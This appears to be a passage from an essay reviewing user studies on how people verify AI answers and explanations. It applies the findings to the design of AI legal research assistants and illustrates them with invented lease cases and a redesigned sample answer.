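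The pattern appeared before current AI models. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 1,626 people on three tasks. Two involved judging whether a review was positive. The third used 20 practice questions from the American law school admission test, which requires logical reasoning but no knowledge of law. The AI got 65% of these right, and people in a pilot got 67% right without its help.

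Seeing the AI's answer and confidence score raised people's accuracy on the admission questions by about a fifth. Adding an argument for the answer did not raise it significantly further. The arguments were good, since the researchers condensed them from a test preparation book or, where the AI had picked a wrong option, wrote them themselves. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an argument for its answer did worse than people who saw only the answer and confidence score.

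The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy there when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, so participants learned to rely on it less.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared passages and explanations directly. Eighty online workers judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were false. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and 78% of them reached the right verdict. The table gives the workers' accuracy, split by whether the model's usual one-sided explanation was right.

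| What people saw | When the explanation was right | When the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| An AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and an AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people with passages were right 73% of the time and took two and a half minutes per claim, while people with explanations were right 74% of the time and took one minute. But people with a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help, and many of them said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

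The last row matters most for AI legal assistants, because many of them supply both sources and an explanation. When the explanation was wrong, people who had both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. They seem to have read the passages, since they took slightly longer than the passages-only group. The explanation apparently reduced the benefit of the passages. With only 16 people in each group, this result is a reason to run a larger test on lawyers, not to remove explanations.

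Someone who accepted every AI verdict without reading further would have been right 78% of the time, more often than either the people given passages or the people given explanations. This is awkward for anyone who wants a person to make the final decision, although accepting every verdict would also have meant catching none of the errors. People improve on the AI's accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce, and in this experiment they did not.

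### Arguments for both sides

To counter misleading one-sided arguments, Si and colleagues asked the model to explain both why each claim was true and why it was false, much like a single-round debate. Readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when the usual one-sided explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% when it was right, because they now had to choose between two arguments and sometimes chose the wrong one.

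On these figures, giving readers both sides raises accuracy by 21 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 14 when the AI is right. This improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time (14 / 35), and few people would use an assistant with that error rate. A reader who cares much more about missed errors than about false alarms could still prefer getting both sides at a lower error rate, but would do about as well with the passages.

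A language model can argue well for something false. One claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers, when he actually ranked fifth. Asked to support the claim, the model stated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia, and some readers believed it. About 42% of the reasons people gave for their decisions were based on which side sounded stronger.

Bansal and colleagues had tried a more selective version, in which people saw an argument for the AI's second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. People became less inclined to follow the AI in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because it is easier to doubt an answer than to find a better one.

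These results may make the prospects for law look worse than they are. Torre's rank is a matter of record, so one of the two arguments had to contain a falsehood. But honest lawyers can disagree about whether two late payments in five months are "frequent", and both sides can cite real decisions. A two-sided answer could cite *Birch v. Lowe* for the tenant and *Marsh v. Reed* for the landlord without inventing anything, and the reader could open both decisions. Arguing both sides of whether *Marsh v. Reed* exists would be pointless, since a database search settles it.

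### Making an answer easier to verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. This would explain why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. Describing how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't let the person verify it. If a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors it weighed most heavily, the judge learns something about the system but still can't tell whether the prediction is right.

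Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 published results, checking in each case whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. They judged that the explanation did not enable verification in 24 of the results. In 21 of these, the team failed to beat both partners, and in the other three it beat them both with and without the explanation. In the remaining five results, they judged that the explanation did enable verification, and the team beat both partners every time. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. A fairer test would have someone classify the explanations before the experiments began.

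One of the five successes, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), asked people which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

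The drawn route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit on the largest mazes, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, but not on small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to effort. Tracing the route to look for a wall takes about as much work as solving a small maze, but much less than solving a large one. In their later experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more. In the checking model, the first change lowers c and the second raises L. People seem to weigh the effort of checking, at least roughly, which is more encouraging than if they simply trusted any answer that came with an explanation.

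Legal research is like the large maze in that finding the decisions takes hours, while reading a quoted passage takes minutes. But a flaw in a legal argument is harder to see than a wall in a maze. Lexis+ AI, for example, cited a Missouri case for a statute that the court had struck down in that very case, and the citation looked sound until someone read the decision.

Fok and Weld describe a variation on the maze that fits law better. Suppose the question is which of three exits is closest. A route to one exit proves that the exit is reachable, but gives the reader no information about the other two. They predict, but have not tested, that showing this one route would not help, while showing the shortest routes to all three exits would. In the lease dispute, quoting *Alder v. Finch* proves that the landlord has some authority on his side. The judge needs to know which side has the better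 authority, so she needs the best decision for each. This is a stronger argument for two-sided answers than the experiment with Wikipedia claims, provided each side comes with sources the reader can check. Even then, the reader can't verify that the search found the best sources.

Fok and Weld think an explanation's verifiability matters more than its faithfulness for a single decision, but they accept that faithful explanations help people find faults in a system and learn when to rely on it.

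### Readers who never check

Making an answer easy to verify helps only people who try to verify it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could check the answers by following the links provided, clicking a button that opened a web search, or using any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

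Most participants visited an ordinary web page to check either all six questions (82 people) or none (63). Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. Those who already trusted chatbots were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions, which is a poor way to test its answer.

Visiting more web pages did not predict better accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, though they may simply have been better researchers. The questions had been chosen because sources conflict on them, so a hasty search could easily confirm the mistake.

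The experiment also varied the chatbot's manner. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one that gave the same answers but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version, based on the coefficient in the study's statistical model. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of them saw it as a reason to trust the chatbot less.

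Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Fok and Weld make the same point with two imaginary people who can always tell when an AI is wrong. The AI is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI, they reach only 82% and 55%, despite catching every error. A lawyer who correctly rejects an assistant's reading of *Birch v. Lowe* still has to work out what the case held.

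The warmth result needs to be replicated, because Yazan and colleagues tested many effects and a p-value of 0.03 can turn up by chance. The split between people who check and people who don't is much clearer, and it makes any average detection rate hard to interpret. If readers in an experiment catch half of the errors, each reader may be catching half, or half of the readers may be catching nearly all of them and the rest almost none. In the second case, a law firm would do better to find out who isn't checking than to buy an assistant with better citations.

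### Law students and court files

The closest experiment to legal practice is about default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant never responds to a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had given judgment for the company collecting the debt. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment altogether, for example because the claim was too old. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

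The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not, with a short explanation and quotations that open in the original file. It extracts and checks the quotations before writing its answer. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When students rejected a case over the date of the last payment, those with the assistant were right 57% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

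Assisted students also found more of the real defects. Unaided students caught about 67 of 89 defects and assisted students about 75, based on adding up the reported rates for each requirement. Six of the eight extra catches involved the requirement that the company not ask for more money than it claimed in its original complaint. Assisted students caught one fewer defect involving the debtor's address.

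These defects were in the court files. Worledge and colleagues report that students also caught most of the assistant's own mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. The losses were smaller than the gains. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, which suggests they did more than approve its recommendations, although differences this small could be chance.

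The experiment can't show how much the quotations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The scoring may also have favoured the assisted group. If a student ran out of time, the software counted the remaining requirements as satisfied, so any defects that slower reviewers hadn't reached would count as missed. But the unaided students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, which probably made them a tougher comparison than the court's usual review. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none, though six had major defects.

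Students saved the most time on requirements where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact that takes seconds to confirm. This fits Fok and Weld's account well. Deciding whether a tenant is "frequently" late would be a harder test, because no single quotation settles it.

Of the earlier trials that Worledge and colleagues review, a 2024 trial by Nielsen and colleagues comes closest to separating evidence from summaries. In it, 206 law students read legal complaints, some with AI-written summaries and some with AI highlighting on the original text. Highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps readers in the original text, where they can see the words around each highlight.

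There is much less evidence about practising lawyers and judges. Only one trial in that review used practising lawyers. Four lawyers checked dataset licences, and the researchers measured the time saved but not the change in accuracy. Williams observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change rapidly.

Interviews offer some evidence, though they can't show how often people catch errors. Some of the public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) thought misleading summaries and misread cases were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described asking the Westlaw and Lexis assistants questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable and cited real cases, and the lawyer discovered the mistake only by reading the cited case.

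## How should evidence and reasoning be presented?

Many readers never open an answer's sources, so the layout of the answer largely determines which evidence they see. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often people used the references in several chatbots' answers. ChatGPT's users used them most, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Most people were satisfied, even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

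This suggests a practical rule for designers: anything that could change the reader's decision should be visible without a click.

### How much to show at first

Showing everything at once has a drawback. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that divides an AI answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence in the source papers. It also marks unsupported claims and lists points in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, one with this interface and one with ordinary links from sentences to source passages.

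Participants' trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail, but they changed the drafts no more than they did with ordinary links. The final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, where 1 means no changes. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and one complained of windows that showed "only a line or two at a time".

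The score counts changed words, so it can't show whether people corrected the mistakes that mattered. Replacing "seven" with "two" in an answer about a lease changes only one word but could change the outcome. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that more sceptical readers will check more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing simple cues first and letting people open the details, but they have not tested this. Mallah's 2017 survey made a similar suggestion.

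### Linking each statement to its passage

The best evidence for precise links between a summary and its source comes from medicine. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) put AI summaries of medical notes beside the notes. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty people answered questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors. They got 70% right with the links and 12.5% without them. On summaries that experts had already corrected, the scores were 90% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance.

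The first gain is very large, but each percentage comes from only about 40 answers. The notes were also short, at around 300 words, and the questions steered people towards the errors. A lawyer reading a 40-page decision gets no such hint, but she would also need much longer to find the passage herself, so a good link would save her more time.

Medical experts checked 159 of the links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Most of the wrong links came from errors in the summary. Such a link can still help, because the reader sees a passage that contradicts the statement.

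Links should open the source with the surrounding text visible. For example, the holding in *Marsh v. Reed* reads, "Missing the rent day twice in five months after a written warning is enough for section 12." A lawyer shown only this sentence in a pop-up could not tell whether both late payments came after the warning or only the second.

### Marking what is quoted, paraphrased or inferred

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) classifies statements by how far they depart from their sources. Its categories apply to *Birch v. Lowe* as follows.

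| Type | Relation to the source | Example | What the reader must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | The same words | "Two late payments in three months do not amount to frequent lateness." | Whether the context changes the meaning |
| Paraphrased | The same information in other words | Paying late twice in three months is not frequent lateness. | The context and the rewording |
| Entailed | No more information than the source | Two late payments are not always frequent lateness. | The context and the logical step |
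| Abstractive | Possibly more information than the source | A landlord can't end a lease over two late payments. | Everything, including whether any source supports it |

One study compared seven systems, ranging from search-engine-style output to freely worded summaries. As the output became more freely worded, people rated the answers up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50% and people took up to three times as long to check the citations.

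A legal answer can't consist only of quotations, because no court has ruled on this tenant's case. Labelling each statement "quoted", "paraphrased" or "inferred" could show the lawyer where to spend her time checking. Software can confirm the label "quoted" by matching the words against the source, but telling a paraphrase from an inference takes judgement, and a language model may get it wrong. When in doubt, the assistant should use "inferred", since that label invites the most checking. Worledge and colleagues measured how long people took to check each kind of statement, but didn't test whether labels helped them.

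### JudgmentLens

In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) combined several of these ideas in a system that helps people without legal training read a Chinese court judgment. They first surveyed 34 people who had been involved in legal proceedings and interviewed six of them. One man who had lost a debt case said AI tools had explained legal terms to him, but he had wanted to know why the judge found his screenshots of bank transfers insufficient.

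JudgmentLens presents a court judgment through a summary, a timeline and a graph that connects the evidence to the ruling. A table lists each piece of evidence, what it was meant to prove, whether the court accepted it and why. An icon beside each item opens the judgment at the relevant paragraph and highlights the text. Readers can choose between beginner, standard and professional levels of detail.

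Sixteen laypeople each used JudgmentLens to answer five questions about one judgment and an ordinary PDF reader to answer five about another. Both judgments concerned thefts and were 14 pages long. The researchers varied which judgment was paired with which system and which system came first.

| Measure | PDF reader | JudgmentLens | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 14.69 minutes | 10.44 minutes | Yes |
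| Reported understanding, out of 7 | 3.95 | 5.45 | Yes |
| Workload, out of 7 (lower is better) | 4.61 | 2.96 | Yes |
| Tested comprehension, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.81 | No |

The 95% confidence interval for the comprehension gain runs from −0.11 to 2.24 points, so JudgmentLens may have improved comprehension considerably or not at all. Saving four minutes without an obvious loss of comprehension is useful in itself, especially for someone who might otherwise give up reading the judgment.

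Reported understanding is a much weaker sign of success, because it partly measures how easy the reading felt. For example, readers rated whether they could "easily and smoothly" extract the main facts and outcome. A tidy timeline with one wrong date would earn the same rating. The researchers had checked the content by hand beforehand and planted no errors, so the study did not test whether readers would feel well informed by false content. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw AI explanations missed more errors than the other groups but were just as confident.

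The links were also less precise than they looked. One participant found that a link could open several related passages, all of which the reader then had to read. This raises c, the effort a check takes in the checking model, and a busy reader may stop using such links.

In a follow-up, the same people read a third judgment with a PDF reader and the chatbot DeepSeek. One struggled to ask questions because "I did not know which points were important". The comparison is only suggestive, since the chatbot always came last and with a different case. Still, chat has a real weakness when users don't know what to ask. A tenant who has never heard of *Marsh v. Reed*, for example, won't think to ask about written warnings.

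### Contrary authority and what the search missed

Under the rule about clicks, the answer should show the strongest decision against its conclusion beside the strongest decision for it. Showing arguments for both sides had mixed results in experiments on factual claims, but in law both sides often have real authority. The answer should also explain what distinguishes the two decisions. JudgmentLens lists the similarities and differences between similar cases and the limits of the comparison, without applying the outcome of one case to another.

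PaperTrail's list of omitted points could help readers catch some omissions, such as a summary leaving out the judge's remark about warnings in *Birch v. Lowe*. Readers also need a report on the search, because the list could not reveal a decision that the search never retrieved.

In *AI in Legal Research and Writing Applications*, the Canadian Association of Law Libraries says vendors should disclose details of each collection their tool uses, including the jurisdiction, the level of court, the earliest date, the date of the last update and any gaps. It says they should also identify what the tool leaves out when it produces an answer, such as material the user has not paid for.

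These disclosures describe the product, but a lawyer also needs to know how the assistant researched her question. The search terms it used are especially useful. In *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research*, a study by Guan, Zou and colleagues (2025), a Chinese labour lawyer had to run separate searches for "year-end bonus" and "annual performance bonus" because courts use both terms for what she considered the same issue. A housing lawyer who saw that the assistant had searched only for "frequently late" might try "missed the rent day" and find *Marsh v. Reed*.

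A report on the search should distinguish between decisions the search found and decisions the assistant read. "Searched all appeal decisions since 1990" sounds thorough even if the assistant opened only the top ten of 300 results. Ordinary software should compile these facts from a log, because a language model asked to describe its own search might invent part of it. There seems to be no experiment on whether such reports help lawyers notice missing cases, and a long report could easily go unread.

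### Stating uncertainty and declining to answer

Showing a confidence score can discourage people from checking an AI's answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI answers to eight hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a graph of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each argument. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

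Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw the graph clicked fewer links and searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for those who saw no scores. One of them explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%.

The shading may have failed partly because a word's score was one minus the probability the model gave it, which can be high even when the word is correct. If "late" and "overdue" are both correct, and the model is 60% likely to write "late" and 40% likely to write "overdue", then "late" gets an uncertainty of 40%. The graph is more worrying for legal assistants because it resembles displayed reasoning. People may have checked less because they found their answers in the graph, or because it looked thorough. The displays also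 differed in format, so the amount of detail may not explain the results.

Naming the cause of the doubt would be more useful than reporting "70% confident", because the lawyer would know what to do next. If a fact is missing, she can ask her client. If the law is unsettled, she can read the decisions, and if the search was narrow, she can widen it. JudgmentLens comes closer to this by labelling statements according to how well the judgment supports them, but it displays the labels under the heading "AI Confidence", which readers could easily mistake for the chance that a statement is true. The heading "Source support" would be clearer.

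Sometimes the assistant should decline to answer. The Canadian Association of Law Libraries advises buyers to ask whether a tool indicates when it can't produce an answer or always produces something. But the assistant seldom needs to refuse the whole question. It could explain both conditions of section 12 and decline only to predict how a court would treat a warning that arrived between two late payments. Wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did.

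### Asking readers to judge first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI's recommendation, for example by making people commit to a judgement before they see it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reports that these functions reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did when people made one-off decisions.

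*AI Watchdog* also cites a later, less encouraging experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help. Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that people may work around or abandon a system that demands too much effort.

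Another difficulty in legal research is that people usually ask an assistant because they don't know the answer. A lawyer new to housing law would only be guessing if she had to predict the outcome first. But she could read the key sentences from *Birch v. Lowe* and *Marsh v. Reed*, note which case seems closer to hers, and then open the assistant's conclusion. This would take perhaps two minutes and might keep her from accepting the conclusion first and finding reasons for it afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this version with lawyers.

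### What different readers need

Guan and colleagues watched and interviewed five Chinese legal practitioners to learn how they search for precedents. The practitioners try several search terms, skim the titles, read the court's opinion and then, if it seems relevant, the facts. One feared that if an AI summarised the material directly, "it's very likely that a point would be overlooked". The practitioners wanted help with each step, such as suggestions for search terms, while keeping control of the search and the legal reasoning. Copying was another irritation, and one participant switched between browser and text editor seven times to record a single precedent.

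A lawyer needs search terms she can change, the court's own words, and a way to export passages with their citations. A sample of five people, mostly junior lawyers, is too small to show how common these needs are, and precedents carry less formal weight in China than in England or America. But lawyers elsewhere probably also need to control the search, because they have no easy way to look for what the assistant missed if they can't change the search terms.

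The only remark about judges in the same study came from a practitioner who thought that a report for a judge "needs to be a bit simpler". A simpler report should not be more one-sided. Another participant described choosing different cases for different clients, and a judge who received such a selection would need to know what it left out. A judge also has to write reasons that the losing side can contest. The best report for her would briefly state the disputed point, then give the best authority for each side, and end with the conclusion.

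People who represent themselves need the most help with checking AI output. *Credible, Not Always Correct* examined 153 accounts posted to six legal and technology forums on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. Only 17.3% mentioned independent checking, such as consulting another AI model, an official source or a professional. In 19.6%, the person asked other users for feedback while they could still act on it.

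People who did ask for feedback did not always get legal advice. In legal forums, 65.9% of human replies discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11.3% in technology forums, where most of the discussion took place. 77% of the accounts described using AI to draft documents, so an error could end up in a letter or court filing. One person nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant because the AI had invented the court's address.

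Such a reader needs plain language, official links for addresses and deadlines, and a system that asks her about any missing facts. Instructions for checking citations should be specific enough for her to follow, such as "Open *Marsh v. Reed* at this paragraph and see whether the tenant had a warning before paying late", rather than a vague "verify all citations". She also needs to know when to take the problem to a legal aid clinic and what to bring.

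### The lease answer, redesigned

The following version is for the landlord's lawyer. The paragraph numbers and search results are invented.

> Did the landlord give the tenant a written warning, and if so, when? The answer depends on this, and the file contains no warning. If there was no warning, the landlord probably may not end the lease. If he gave one before both late payments, he probably may, provided he also proves serious harm. If he gave one between the two payments, I can't reach a conclusion because *Marsh v. Reed* is ambiguous on this point, so paragraphs 15 to 22 are worth reading. The best authority for the tenant is *Birch v. Lowe*, paragraph 31 (open in context): "Two late payments in three months do not amount to frequent lateness." I infer that two in five months should not be enough either, unless the longer period counts against the tenant. The best authority for the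 landlord is *Marsh v. Reed*, paragraph 18 (open in context): "Missing the rent day twice in five months after a written warning is enough for section 12." Section 12 (paraphrased) also requires that the landlord suffer serious harm because of the lateness, and the file contains no evidence of harm. I searched appeal court decisions from 1990 to 30 November 2026 that cite section 12 or *Birch v. Lowe*, and read all 41 that I found. I did not search trial court decisions. You can also open section 12 in full, *Alder v. Finch* (seven late payments in twelve months), the search terms and the citator results.

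A version for a judge would put the two quotations first and hide the conclusions until she had noted which decision seemed closer. One for the tenant would explain "serious harm" and add the deadline for replying to the landlord.

| Choice | Reason | Tested or conjecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the conclusions first and leave *Alder v. Finch* for later | PaperTrail's users found a detailed display harder to use | Conjecture, since nobody compared this layout with a fuller one |
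| Link each quotation to its paragraph | The lawyer can catch a misreading quickly | Tested on short medical notes, where it helped people with errors, but not on legal errors |
| Label statements as quoted, paraphrased or inferred | Statements further from their sources take longer to check | The difference in checking time is tested, but the benefit of labels is conjecture |
| Show the best authority for each side | The lawyer can compare them without a click | Tested on factual claims with mixed results, and conjecture for law |
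| Name the cause of the doubt instead of giving a score | The lawyer learns what to do next | Scores are tested and did not improve accuracy, but this alternative is conjecture |
| Decline to answer one part | The decisions do not settle it | Conjecture |
| Report what the assistant searched and read | The lawyer can spot gaps | Conjecture |
| Ask about the warning first | The lawyer has to think about the fact that matters most | Conjecture, though related methods are tested with mixed results |

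The search report would be good to test first, because it addresses the errors that are hardest for lawyers to find by reading an answer. Researchers could remove *Marsh v. Reed* from the results, give half of a group of lawyers an answer with the search report and the other half the same answer without it, and count how many in each half looked for the missing case.
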